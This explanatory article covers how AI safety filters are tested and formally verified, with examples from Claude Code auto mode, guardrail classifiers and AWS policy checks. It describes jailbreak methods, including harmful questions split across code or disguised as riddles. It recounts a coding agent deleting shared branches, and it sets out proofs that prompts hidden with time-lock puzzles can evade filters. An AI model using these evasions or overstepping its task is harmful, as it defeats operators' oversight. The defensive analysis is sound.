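# Verifying AI safety filters: methods, evidence, and the state of tools such as Swept AI

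## What safety filters are and what it means to verify one

A safety filter blocks or flags harmful requests to a language model, harmful answers from it, or harmful actions by an agent (a program in which a language model runs commands and uses tools). Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, but a filter is a separate program that an operator can adjust or replace without changing the model. Filters are commonly called "guardrails" in the industry. *Building Guardrails for Large Language Models* (Dong, Mu and colleagues, 2024) defines a guardrail as an algorithm that takes a model's inputs or outputs and determines whether and how to intervene to reduce risk.

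Verifying a filter means, loosely, establishing that it does its job. The work can range from running a few hundred examples to proving a theorem, and the kind of filter largely determines which methods are possible.

### The route of one request

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case adapted from the company's internal incident log. A programmer asked a coding agent to "clean up old branches." Branches are parallel versions of a project's code, some stored on the programmer's own machine and others on a server the whole team shares. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those whose names matched a pattern, and issued a command to delete them. The request was not malicious. A deployed system has several places where a filter can act between a request like this and the deletion.

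The simplest filters are written rules and lists, such as a list of banned phrases, a pattern that matches account numbers, or a catalog of known illegal material. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes blocklists from partners such as the Internet Watch Foundation, which the company uses alongside a trained classifier to detect child sexual abuse material. Anyone can read a written rule and work out what it will do. But rules match form rather than meaning, so a rephrased request often gets past them, and no sensible list would include a phrase like "clean up old branches."

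A guardrail classifier is a trained model that gives each text a harm score. One well-known example is Meta's Llama Guard, a fine-tuned language model that takes the user's request and the main model's answer and sorts them into categories the operator has listed. According to *SoK* (2025), a survey of such tools, trained filters capture more complex patterns than rules do and cope better with new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safeguards. *TWGuard* (2026) describes one way to get a score from a language model, in which the filter answers with a single token, in effect "safe" or "unsafe", and the evaluator reads the probability the model gave that token.

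A classifier can check the request, the answer, or both together. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on an earlier Anthropic system that had one classifier for requests and another for answers. Some attackers scattered the pieces of a harmful question through the functions of a computer program and asked the model to reassemble it. Others had the model answer in metaphors that looked harmless to anyone who hadn't seen the question. To counter these attacks, the team used an exchange classifier, which scores the answer together with the request while the model is still producing the answer. This took about 50% more computation, so the team first screened every exchange with a classifier that needed less, and sent only the flagged exchanges (about a tenth of traffic in one version) to the exchange classifier.

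None of this would have saved the branches, because the harm lies in the command, while the request is harmless text and the agent's reply probably is too. *AgentTrust* (2026) gives the example of `rm -rf /`, an instruction to erase everything on a machine. Llama Guard's classification of it will depend on the surrounding words, not on the fact that the erasure is irreversible.

Agents therefore need a filter on proposed actions. In Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, this filter is called auto mode. Its written rules first let through actions that cannot change anything, such as reading a file, and edits inside the project folder, which the programmer can review later. Everything else goes to a language model, which first answers only yes or no and is instructed to err toward blocking. If it flags the action, the model acts as a judge in a second stage, reviewing the same material and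 reasoning step by step before it decides. The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive rationalization cannot sway the verdict. It blocks the branch deletion because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local branches.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August new sessions on several subscription plans would run with this filter switched on. Customers add their own layers. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that engineers at Nuro, a self-driving company, forbid the most dangerous commands in their settings, while the software company Gusto sends its agents' tool traffic through a proxy that inspects prompts. In practice, "the filter" is usually a stack of such layers, so a claim about one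 layer does not necessarily hold for the whole stack.

### Two ways to be wrong

A filter's miss rate is the share of harmful items it lets through, and its false alarm rate is the share of harmless items it blocks. For a guardrail classifier, both rates depend on the threshold, the harm score above which it blocks an item.

In *Beyond Red-Teaming*, Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026) trained three classifiers to detect toxic text and tested each on 100 harmful and 100 harmless items. They built the smallest on BERT, an older and compact language model, and reported its results at two thresholds. The counts below are calculated from their published precision and recall.

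| Threshold | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, let through | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, let through | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.48 | 86 | 14 | 6 | 94 | 14% | 6% |
| 0.13 | 100 | 0 | 59 | 41 | 0% | 59% |

Lowering the same classifier's threshold from 0.48 to 0.13 removes all 14 misses and adds 53 false alarms. The researchers chose 0.48 with a standard formula that gives the two error rates equal weight. They chose 0.13 because it was the lowest score that any harmful item in the test received, which guarantees the zero misses in the second row but doesn't show that the classifier will catch the next harmful item.

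Equal weight is rarely what an operator wants, since nearly all real traffic is harmless. At a false alarm rate of 6%, a service that handles a million harmless messages a day would wrongly block 60,000 of them. Operators therefore often start from the other end. Cunningham and colleagues set the threshold of their exchange classifier so that it would refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and then measured how hard the system was to break. The final version flagged 0.05% of exchanges on live traffic, or 500 in a million. (This is not quite a false alarm rate, because some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful.)

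Adding a second stage to review the first involves the same trade-off. In Anthropic's tests of auto mode, the quick yes-or-no stage blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. Adding the reasoning stage cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The test used only 52 dangerous actions, taken from employees' real sessions, so 17% is about nine cases. In most of the misses that the company examined, the judge had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. For example, it treated "clean up the PR", a remark about a set of proposed code changes, as permission to overwrite the project's history.

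The miss rate was different on other test sets, so a miss rate means very little unless the test set is reported with it. Anthropic later planted a clearly dangerous command in each of 1,053 trials, and auto mode blocked 937 of them, a miss rate of 11%. The rate was 7% on synthetic attacks from a two-week exercise with Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, after Anthropic had strengthened the filter. Anthropic warns against treating that 7% as the rate on real traffic.

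### Testing, verification, validation and certification

Sales language often fails to distinguish between these four. Amy Fox, co-founder of Swept AI, which sells tools for supervising AI agents, told Ann Arbor SPARK that the company likes to joke that it uses "math, not vibes, to prove the trustworthiness of AI systems". An average over test results is also math, but it proves nothing about items outside the test. The largest of the three classifiers that Kezins and colleagues trained, built on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, illustrates the differences between the four.

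Testing means running the filter on chosen items and counting the errors. At a threshold of 0.80, the Llama filter blocked all 100 harmful items and 3 of the 100 harmless ones. These results describe only the 200 items tested. To apply them to next month's traffic, we have to assume that the traffic will resemble the test items and use statistics to estimate the error rates.

Formal verification means proving that a system meets its specification for every input in a stated set, including inputs nobody has tried. A specification is a statement of what the filter must do, precise enough to check. Kezins and colleagues wrote theirs in terms of the network's internal representations, the long lists of numbers it converts each text into. They drew a box around the representations of 10,000 harmful items and required every point in the box to score above the threshold, a requirement the Llama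 filter did not meet.

A box of this kind may contain points that correspond to no actual text, so the failure might be an artifact of the geometry. To check, the researchers ran the classifiers on the harmful items themselves. For all three, some known-harmful prompts scored as low as 0.002 to 0.070, far below the blocking threshold. So a filter with no misses in its 100-item test still missed real harmful prompts that the test had not exposed. Successful verification would have given a formal guarantee, but only for the points in the box.

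Validation means checking whether the specification matches what people need. Here the specification defined "harmful" as toxic, and "toxic" as resembling the items in ToxiGen, a machine-generated dataset of hate speech. Kezins and colleagues state that the guarantee does not cover kinds of harm absent from those items, such as help with weapons, privacy violations or self-harm. A hospital that bought the filter to protect vulnerable patients could therefore have a flawless proof of the wrong property, and further proofs would not fix that. Dong and colleagues give the opposite example of a crime-prevention service, which has to allow talk of guns that a general-purpose filter might block. They want specialists from several disciplines to settle the requirements for each setting, and they cite the engineering standards for road vehicles and aircraft software, which treat specification, verification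 and validation as separate steps.

Certification is a statement by a company or body that a product meets stated requirements. If a vendor sold the Llama filter with a certificate, the certificate might be based on the 200-item test, a proof about some region of the network's internal space, or someone's reading of the vendor's documents, and it could look the same in each case. Confusingly, mathematicians, including Kezins and colleagues, use "certificate" to mean a proved statement, with no institution vouching for it.

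### Why ordinary software verification does not carry over

Engineers have long proved properties of programs. The specification for a routine that sorts a list fits in a sentence (the output contains the same items as the input, in ascending order), and the proof can follow the program line by line. Some proofs limit the guarantees any filter can provide, but there are more basic obstacles to verifying a filter like a sorting routine.

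"Harmful" has no agreed formal definition, and Dong and colleagues note that requirements such as fairness and the absence of toxicity are hard to define without a concrete context. A common substitute is to block any text whose toxicity score exceeds a chosen threshold. This gives engineers something to check, but in Dong and colleagues' view the practice lacks a valid justification.

Text inputs also make verification difficult. Researchers who verify image classifiers usually prove that a picture's label stays the same if each pixel changes only slightly. The set of altered pictures is enormous, but it has a simple shape, and people would agree that they all show the same thing. Text has no comparable set, because one inserted "not" can reverse a sentence, and two requests can mean the same thing but share hardly a word. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the second problem with a request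 for instructions on making hydrochloric acid, posed as a riddle about "winter's breath". Kezins and colleagues consider defining nearness between texts in a workable and meaningful way to be an open problem, so they moved their proof to the network's internal space.

The network itself is also hard to analyze. Unlike a sorting routine, whose lines a person can read and reason about, a classifier with eight billion learned numbers has no line that corresponds to "this is hate speech". An SMT solver, a program that decides whether any values can satisfy a set of logical and arithmetic conditions, can in principle treat a network as one huge set of conditions. This works for small networks of certain types, but Kezins and colleagues report that it does not scale to transformers, the design behind current language models. Faster methods compute approximate bounds on the score instead of exact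 ones, but the approximation error grows from layer to layer until the bounds are too loose to be useful.

More testing does not make up for the missing proof. Reviewing earlier work on image classifiers, DeepMind (2019) reported that many models that appeared robust under weak attacks had essentially 0% accuracy under stronger ones. For filters, narrower statements are left to prove, for example that a rule against recursive deletion fires on every command of a given form, or that every point in a stated region of a classifier's internal space scores above the threshold.

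## Writing down the claim, and what no filter can promise

Suppose a vendor advertises that "our guardrail reliably blocks harmful content." No test result could show this to be false. If a customer finds a harmful message that got through, the vendor can answer that "reliably" never meant "always", or that the filter wasn't meant for that kind of harm. A checkable claim commits its author in advance to what would count against it. For a hospital that runs a chat assistant for patients, a full version might read as follows (all names and numbers are invented):

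> Version 3.2 of the filter, at a threshold of 0.62, checks English-language exchanges between patients and the hospital's assistant, which runs on version 5 of model M. It blocks instructions for self-harm, as the hospital's labeling guide defines them. It misses at most 2% of the harmful exchanges in the assistant's traffic from January to June and blocks at most 0.5% of the harmless ones. At most 10% of users who deliberately try to get around it succeed, given no view of its scores and at most 50 attempts each. Each figure holds at 95% confidence.

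Each part of the claim rules out a different excuse the vendor could give for a failure. If testers drew 1,000 harmful exchanges at random from that traffic and the filter let 40 through, the vendor would have to withdraw the claim.

| Part of the claim | What a reader cannot tell without it |
|---|---|
| Filter version and threshold | Whether the filter in use, at its current setting, is the one somebody tested. |
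| Content class | Which harms count. A filter for hate speech may do nothing about self-harm. |
| Language and setting | Whether the result carries over to Spanish, to a different service, or to a different model behind the filter. |
| Population of inputs | Whether the test items resemble the traffic the filter will face. |
| Attacker's powers | Whether the figure covers people who are trying to beat the filter, and how much they know and how often they may try. |
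| Maximum miss rate | How many misses would refute the claim. |
| Confidence level | How often the testing procedure would yield a false ceiling through an unlucky draw of items (at 95%, no more than one time in 20). |
| Maximum false alarm rate | Whether the filter achieves its low miss rate by blocking nearly everything. |

Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, recommend much the same form. They would replace a rule that a system must never output X, where X is defined by meaning or effect, with a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated adversary. They also want anyone who gives an assurance to name who reviews the errors and to consider what the filter withholds, because a false alarm can do harm. The hospital's filter might block a parent's question about which medicines to lock up.

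### Where people disagree about harm

The content class is the hardest part of the claim to define, because someone usually has to judge whether a message is harmful. The hospital can write a labeling guide, but two people who follow it will still disagree about some messages, which limits how precise the claim can be.

In *Guarding with Judgment* (2026), which covers requests with images as well as text, two annotators judged 27,819 requests and candidate answers. For each, they chose whether a system should allow it, warn, review or refuse. They agreed on 23,787, or 85.5%. Only 518 of the 4,032 disagreements were between "warn" and "review"; in the rest, at least one annotator had chosen to allow or refuse. A filter that copied one annotator perfectly would therefore disagree with the other on 14.5% of the items. Better engineering cannot reduce that figure, but a clearer guide might, and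 a third person can settle the disputes.

Raw agreement is also misleadingly high when most items are harmless. Two people who each marked a random 10% of messages as harmful would agree 82% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators rated prompts that a strong guardrail classifier had misjudged. With the ratings reduced to two categories, kappa was 0.55, which is usually considered moderate. Kappa would probably be higher on ordinary traffic, since these prompts were borderline by design, but many of a filter's apparent errors are on borderline prompts.

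Agreement also varies with the kind of harm. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, compared GPT-4o's verdicts with human annotators' on a 5% sample. Kappa was 0.71 for harmful instructions, 0.59 for misinformation and conspiracy theories, and 0.56 for deliberately ambiguous prompts. It is therefore easier to define what a 2% limit on misses means for bomb recipes than for misinformation.

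Automated graders also disagree with one another. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026), five language models labeled chatbot answers about drugs and weapons, and pairs of models disagreed on 10% to 20% of them. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.66 between two guardrail classifiers, Llama Guard and WildGuard, and less than 0.5 between each of them and a third automated judge. The three still gave broadly similar trends when averaged over many samples, so changing the grader may affect comparisons between systems less than it affects absolute rates.

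Raters disagree for different reasons, which call for different remedies. Oesterling and colleagues studied the DICES dataset, in which 123 people rated each of 350 chatbot conversations. Some raters marked a conversation as unsafe because of what the user had written, although their task was to judge the chatbot's reply. Clearer instructions and training can fix that. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The policy was unclear on whether such replies were acceptable, so someone had to decide and rewrite it. Other disagreements were between social groups. For example, college-educated raters as a group judged a reply that suggested tea for a cough to be unsafe, while those with a high school education or less did not. Making the policy clearer on such cases means choosing whose view prevails.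 Majority voting, the usual practice, hides the difference between these kinds of disagreement, and it erased objections that most of the demographic groups in the study had raised.

In the hospital's case, the claim should therefore include the labeling guide, the number of labelers, and how they settled disputes. The vendor could also report a separate miss rate for messages that every labeler judged harmful. A 2% ceiling would have a clear meaning for those messages, whereas on disputed ones part of the filter's measured error depends on who did the labeling.

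### Prompts that a faster filter cannot read

Even with a perfect definition of harm, some guarantees would be impossible, including that a filter will catch every harmful prompt no matter which model it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem against this one. For any program that can generate many different innocent prompts, there exist a language model and a second program, about as fast as the first, whose prompts make that model produce harmful output. No filter that runs significantly faster than the model can tell the two programs' prompts apart.

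The proof assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, which cryptographers believe but have not proved. Such a puzzle hides a message that anyone can recover, but only after a long computation that extra processors cannot shorten. In the version Ball and colleagues use, the maker multiplies two large primes, p and q, to get n, and then picks a number r. To find the solution, a solver starts with r and squares it t times, keeping only the remainder after division by n at each step. The maker knows p and q, so they can reach the solution faster by finding the remainder e when 2^t is divided by (p − 1)(q − 1), then computing the remainder when r^e is divided by n.

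Both methods give the same answer in a small example. Let p = 3, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, so that n = 33. Squaring r ten times, taking the remainder on division by 33 each time, gives 16. For the shortcut, divide 2^10 = 1,024 by 20 to get a remainder of 4, then calculate 2^4, which is also 16. With very large primes and a large t, the maker can still finish quickly, while everyone else has to do all t squarings.

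An attacker can encrypt a harmful request with a key derived from the puzzle's solution. The encrypted request and the puzzle together form a string of bits that looks random, and the attacker still has to make it look like a prompt. A text generator can do this because it uses random bits to choose its words. If "cat" and "dog" are equally likely to come next, a 0 might select one and a 1 the other. The attacker supplies that string in place of the random bits, and the resulting text has practically the same statistics as any innocent prompt. The model in the proof recovers the bits from the words, does the t squarings to solve the puzzle, decrypts the request and carries it out.

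The argument depends on the gap in computing power, since a filter that could perform t squarings would open the puzzle too. Ball and colleagues consider the gap realistic because an operator with a trustworthy filter as powerful as the model could use the filter's underlying system instead of the untrusted model, and would otherwise have to explain why the filter itself deserved trust. They also prove two versions that do not need the gap. In one, the model shares a secret key with the attacker. In the other, the model has a public key, which the attacker uses to encrypt requests that only the model can decrypt. Both versions defeat even filters that run much longer than the model, provided those filters cannot break the encryption. These versions rest on weaker cryptographic assumptions, but they require the model to cooperate with the attacker.

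How much this should worry the hospital depends partly on who trained its model. Ball and colleagues designed their model to look for hidden puzzles, and they concede that its behavior may be contrived. They answer that theoretical weaknesses have become real before. In 2016 a thief took more than $60 million from contracts on the Ethereum blockchain through a flaw that had once seemed an unlikely edge case. That reply has some force if the model comes from a supplier who might have planted such behavior, but less if the operator trained the model and has no reason to suspect a hidden decoder. In either case, the theorem shows that some such model exists, not that anyone is running one. Still, it is a reason to name the model in the claim, and to doubt a vendor who promises the same miss rate whichever model the filter protects.

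A cruder version of the trick needs no cryptography. Attackers showed this by hiding the pieces of a question in a computer program for Anthropic's model to reassemble.

### Harm that does not show in the answer

Checking outputs has limits too, although a filter that reads the answer can ignore how the attacker disguised the request. Ball and colleagues prove in a separate theorem that for every language model there exist a second model, about as fast, and a standard of harm by which the second model's answers are harmful, yet no efficient filter can distinguish them from the first model's answers. This time the result holds even if the filter runs longer than the model. The second model hides time-lock puzzles in its answers, with t set so high that no filter can solve them in any practical amount of time.

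How far the theorem applies depends on how harm is judged. In the proof, the judge is an oracle, an idealized judge that opens the hidden puzzle and rates the message inside, and neither the model nor the filter can consult it. Ball and colleagues interpret the oracle as the environment, or nature, judging the answer. But an ordinary reader cannot recover the hidden message either, so the theorem is a poor match for a nerve agent recipe, which is dangerous because a reader can understand it. Ball and colleagues accept that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognize. Their example of a hard case is a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly recommending the exclusion of certain clients. The damage may become visible only after somebody has carried out the plan. Most instructions for self-harm are closer to the recipe, so the theorem does little to weaken the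 hospital's claim. It is a much more serious problem for a claim to block "harmful advice" of every kind.

Letting a filter rewrite prompts, instead of only rejecting them, does not solve the problem in general. Ball and colleagues prove a similar result for such filters, assuming some watermarks (hidden statistical marks in text) survive the kind of rewriting the filter does.

### An argument from Gödel

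*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2025) concludes more broadly that for any policy on any AI system, there are adversarial prompts that evade it. Its sole author, Apostol Vassilev, is a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). After *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026, NIST issued a news release that called it a "NIST Mathematical Proof". The proof is Vassilev's, though, and is not a NIST standard.

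Vassilev starts from Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. Roughly, if a set of axioms is consistent, is strong enough for arithmetic, and has consequences that a program can list, then some true statements cannot be proved from it. Vassilev uses a later version by Gregory Chaitin, which concerns the lengths of computer programs.

1. A policy blocks some set of prompts. The set is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding harmless text, such as a question about the weather and an instruction to ignore it.
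2. Choose a number n. For a blocked prompt x, consider the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits." Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many blocked prompts.
3. Take a checker that accepts only valid proofs of true statements. Write a search program that goes through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs, from short to long, and outputs the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of the statement.
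4. This search program is short. Writing down n takes about log₂ n bits, and the rest of the program stays the same whatever n is. For a large enough n, the whole program is shorter than n bits.
5. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than n bits would have output x, and the statement about x would be false. But the checker accepts only true statements. So the search never succeeds, and the checker can never confirm the statement for any of the infinitely many prompts of which it is true.

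The argument so far applies Chaitin's theorem to blocked prompts. Vassilev then concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade the policy, but this does not follow. The unprovable statement is about how short a program can produce x, not about whether x is harmful. The policy already blocks x, and a filter can block a prompt without proving anything about program lengths. The five steps apply equally to a filter that rejects every prompt, which no prompt can evade.

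Vassilev offers a second theorem for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length, but it has further problems. If n is somewhat larger than the longest prompt, a program that contains the prompt and prints it has fewer than n bits, so the statement is false for every prompt. Failing to prove a false statement is not a defect in a checker, yet Vassilev counts this case as support for the theorem because no checker can prove the statement.

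With a smaller n, the search program may not fit, because it has to include the filter, or an equally accurate description of it, to list what the filter blocks. A filter with eight billion learned numbers at 16 bits each takes up 128 billion bits. A prompt of a million tokens takes up about 32 million bits, at Vassilev's average of four characters per token and eight bits per character. Unless somebody could compress that filter about 4,000-fold, no value of n would make the argument work.

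According to NIST's release, Vassilev recommends constant red-teaming, continuous updates, and preparations to limit the damage when an attack succeeds. This advice is sensible even without the proof. The attack studies he cites, one of which found near-perfect success against AI agents, support it better than Gödel's theorem does.

### Claims that survive

Amer and colleagues prove a sound theorem close to the one Vassilev wanted. They call a filter exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. For a model able to produce any finite text, an exact filter exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can always determine whether a given text is forbidden. The core of the proof is that an exact filter amounts to such a program, and any such program can serve as an exact filter.

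A policy that bans a list of phrases is decidable, but a policy that bans every program that would delete files when run is not. A program might first run a long calculation and delete the files only if the calculation ends. To classify all such programs correctly, a filter would have to determine which calculations ever end, and Alan Turing proved that no program can do this in general. Every filter for an undecidable policy misclassifies infinitely many texts.

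Amer and colleagues use a construction to show that infinitely many texts can still make up a negligible share of what a system produces. For any fixed pattern of use, some finite set of texts covers all but 0.1% of the output. A filter that passes only the permitted texts in that set never passes a forbidden text, and it wrongly blocks less than 0.1% of the output. This also proves only that a filter exists, since no general method can build such filters for an undecidable policy. If a model's answers have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so an exact filter exists in principle, at least as a table of verdicts too large to build.

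The theorems therefore count against promises of perfection and promises that cover every possible model. They do not apply to the hospital's claim, which allows for errors and specifies the model, traffic and attackers it covers. Proofs about restricted sets also remain possible, for example that a filter stops every command on a fixed list, provided every command passes through the filter before running.

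The hospital's claim sets separate upper limits for ordinary traffic and for deliberate attacks because, as Amer and colleagues point out, a low average error on ordinary traffic does not limit the damage from attacks. Suppose one use in 100,000 comes from an attacker, and one attack in 20 succeeds. A service with a million uses a day would then release a forbidden answer every other day on average, however well the filter handled everyone else. None of the theorems gives the attack success rate, so testers have to estimate it by attacking the filter.

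## Proving that written rules and action limits hold

When a customer-service agent pays a refund, it sends the payment system a structured call containing a tool name, an order number, a dollar amount and perhaps a record of a manager's approval. A filter on such calls only has to compare numbers and look up permissions. Full proof is practical for these filters because they avoid the obstacles to a proof about hate speech. A rule such as "at most $100" needs no labeling guide, applies to amounts on a single number line, and is short enough to write as a formula.

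### Searching for a counterexample

Suppose a shop lets its agent refund up to $100 alone and up to $1,000 with a manager's approval. Let a be the amount, and let p stand for "a manager has approved". The filter's rule is:

> allow ⇔ (a ≤ 100) ∨ (p ∧ a ≤ 1000)

In words, the filter allows a refund exactly when (⇔) the amount is at most $100, or (∨) a manager has approved it and (∧) the amount is at most $1,000. The shop wants proof of two properties, in which → means "implies" and ¬ means "not".

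| Property | As a formula | A violation would need |
|---|---|---|
| No refund above $100 without approval | (allow ∧ a > 100) → p | allow ∧ a > 100 ∧ ¬p |
| No refund above $1,000 at all | allow → a ≤ 1000 | allow ∧ a > 1000 |

An SMT solver checks a property by searching for values that satisfy the rule but violate the property, rather than by testing one amount after another. Any such values are a counterexample, such as a refund that the filter allows but the property forbids. Roughly, the solver treats each comparison, such as a ≤ 100, as an on/off switch. It picks a setting of the switches that satisfies the logic, then calculates whether any number fits that setting. If none does, it records the conflict and tries another setting, until it has found a number or ruled out every setting.

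The filter can allow a refund in two ways. For the first property, one way requires a ≤ 100, which contradicts a > 100, and the other requires p, which contradicts ¬p. For the second property, both ways contradict a > 1000. The solver therefore reports that each violation is unsatisfiable, meaning that no values produce it, which proves both properties for every amount.

If a programmer had forgotten the ceiling and written (a ≤ 100) ∨ p, the solver would have shown the programmer a counterexample to the second property, such as an approved refund of $1,001.

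The solver checks only the properties someone has written down. A refund of minus $50 satisfies the rule and both properties, though it might charge the customer. A filter that blocked every refund would also satisfy both, so the shop needs another property that requires it to allow some refunds, such as (0 < a ∧ a ≤ 100) → allow.

### What the refund proof leaves out

Fifty refunds of $100 come to $5,000, five times what a manager may approve, yet each satisfies both properties. The rule applies to each call separately, so proving that it holds does not limit the total. The shop could add a variable s for the amount already refunded that day and require s + a ≤ 1000, which would stop the eleventh $100 refund. But if s counts refunds per customer, a thief with fifty accounts can still collect the $5,000. And if two calls arrive together, both may read s = 900 before the system has recorded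 either payment.

A wrong amount causes a different problem. Suppose the shop owes a customer $9.50 and the language model fills in $95. The filter allows the refund, both properties hold, and the shop overpays by $85.50. The result can be worse if the filter relies on a language model to extract the amount from the conversation instead of reading it from the call. The filter might then check $95 while the payment system pays $950. The theorem still holds for the amount the filter checked, but the agent has broken the limit. A filter should therefore read the same field that the payment system acts on. It should also take p from the system that records approvals, since a customer may persuade an agent to claim that a manager agreed.

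Oracle, the database and cloud company, describes a similar design and openly acknowledges these limits. It uses "formal policy verification" to mean checking structured action plans against formally specified policies, and it states that this does not prove the AI model or the whole agent system correct. The check also depends on what the policies cover and whether the facts supplied to it are accurate. In Oracle's example, an agent may not shut down a production machine without an approved change request. If someone has labeled a production machine as a test machine, the check will permit the shutdown even though its logic is correct. Oracle presents the design as a concept and gives no measurements.

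### Cedar and the gateway

Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a filter on agents' actions that works much like the refund rule. The filter became generally available in March 2026, according to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Its rules are written in Cedar, an open-source language that AWS designed for permissions. A Cedar policy specifies who may take which action on which resource, and under what conditions. Classmethod's *Policy feature (preview) has been added to Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives an example in which a user with the role "refund-agent" may call a refund tool when the amount is less than 200.

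A team can write a policy in Cedar or describe its rules in English and have a language model draft the policy. The service then checks the draft against the tool's schema, which lists the fields the tool accepts. According to AWS's documentation, it next uses automated reasoning to check for policies that are too permissive or too restrictive, or that contain conditions nothing can satisfy. The team can run the policy in a mode that only logs decisions before switching to one that enforces them.

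When the agent calls a tool, the call goes through a gateway outside the agent's own code, where Cedar's engine evaluates it. The engine denies the call unless some policy permits it, and a policy that forbids the call overrides any that permit it. No prompt can change this decision, because the engine reads the call's fields and does not interpret the conversation. But an agent with another route to the payment system can still bypass the gateway.

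The language model can also introduce errors when it drafts the policy. If a manager asks for refunds "up to $200" and the model writes "less than 200", the filter will block a refund of exactly $200. If the model writes 1,000 where the manager said 100, a general search for policies that permit or forbid everything won't flag the mistake. To catch it, someone has to read the number or state the $100 limit separately as a property to prove.

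### From a policy document to a verdict

A second AWS product, Automated Reasoning checks, tests whether a chatbot's answers follow from written rules, such as whether an answer about a refund follows from an airline's policy. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025) offers "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that answers adhere to a customer's rules. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by the product's developers An, Bayless and colleagues, describes the process.

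1. A language model goes through the policy document passage by passage and turns the rules into variables and formulas. The system merges variables that seem to mean the same thing.
2. The customer's experts can review the formulas, either in logic or in templated English, and try them on test questions. This step is optional.
3. When the chatbot answers a question, three language models separately translate the exchange into premises and a conclusion.
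4. An SMT solver checks whether the three translations are logically equivalent. If they are not, the verdict is "translation ambiguous".
5. If they agree, the solver looks for a case in which the policy and the premises hold but the conclusion fails. If there is none, the verdict is "valid". If the conclusion can never hold, it is "invalid", and if it holds in some cases but not others, "satisfiable".

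An and colleagues illustrate the process with a park's admission fees. A senior with $35.40 asks whether that is enough in the low season, and the chatbot wrongly says no. Without credits, the $37.50 low-season fee comes to $35.75 after a 40% senior discount, a $10 processing fee and 10% tax. But the park sells credits at 60 cents for each dollar of admission. Using them caps the discount at 25%, which raises the fee before tax to $38.125, but the visitor can cover $15 of that with credits that cost $9. This brings the total with tax to just under $35.34. The solver found this case and returned "satisfiable", while two Claude models that judged the same answer in prose accepted it.

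The solver's verdict follows from the formulas, but that does not guarantee that the translations in steps 1 and 3 are correct. In one test, an airline's refund policy began with a broad statement that passengers who did not travel on a flight that operated get no refund, and listed exceptions much later. The language model did not treat these as exceptions, so its formulas made it logically impossible for the airline to have refused to board a passenger.

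The solver can also check only what the formulas' variables can express. AWS warns in *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* that the statement "I can submit my homework late because I have a fake doctor's note" might pass as valid if no variable records whether the note is fake. It also tells customers to use other filters against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads. The checks only report their verdicts, so the customer's program has to decide whether to withhold an answer.

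### What the 99% figure measures

In AWS's own test of the service, An and colleagues altered some of the answers in ConditionalQA, a public set of questions about policy documents, by removing a condition, reversing the claim or merging contradictory conditions. This gave them 377 answers that the service should approve and 186 that it should not. They ran each answer three times, for 1,689 decisions, using formulas that no person had reviewed. They compared the service with alternatives including language models acting as judges and LINC, an earlier research system that also translates text into logic.

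| Method | Good answers approved (of 1,131) | Bad answers approved (of 558) | Share of approvals that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's checks, three translations must agree | 169 | 10 | 94.4% |
| AWS's checks, one translation | 317 | 27 | 92.2% |
| Three language-model judges must agree | 366 | 30 | 92.4% |
| LINC | 75 | 1 | 98.7% |

An and colleagues report "soundness" of 99.4% because only ten of all 1,689 decisions were wrong approvals. In logic, a sound checker makes no wrong approvals. A system that approved nothing would score 100% on AWS's measure, and An and colleagues acknowledge that the measure rewards abstention. If an operator withheld every answer not marked valid, the miss rate would be 1.8% and the false alarm rate 85%.

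AWS claims in *Prove It, Part 2*, an explainer for start-ups, that more than 99% of "valid" verdicts on this dataset were correct. The paper's counts give 94.4%, or about one wrong verdict in 18. Requiring three translations to agree mainly made the system approve less often. It cut wrong approvals from 27 to 10 but also cut correct ones from 317 to 169, so the share of approvals that were correct rose by only about two percentage points.

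An and colleagues defend the caution by arguing that a regulated business can revise a doubtful answer or pass it to a person. They collected policies from six businesses and had a language model rewrite rejected answers using the solver's feedback. After three rounds, the share of valid answers rose from 9% to 46%, although the same system gave the feedback and graded the answers. They concede that mechanically altered answers may not resemble real chatbot mistakes. The altered test set is not public, so outsiders cannot repeat the measurement.

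In a small case study of the airline policy, people spent several hours reviewing the formulas. Correct approvals then rose from 11 to 20 out of 44, and wrong approvals fell from two to none out of 18. About two-thirds of the test items were not held out from the review, so the reviewers may have fitted the formulas to them.

### When the formula is not what people meant

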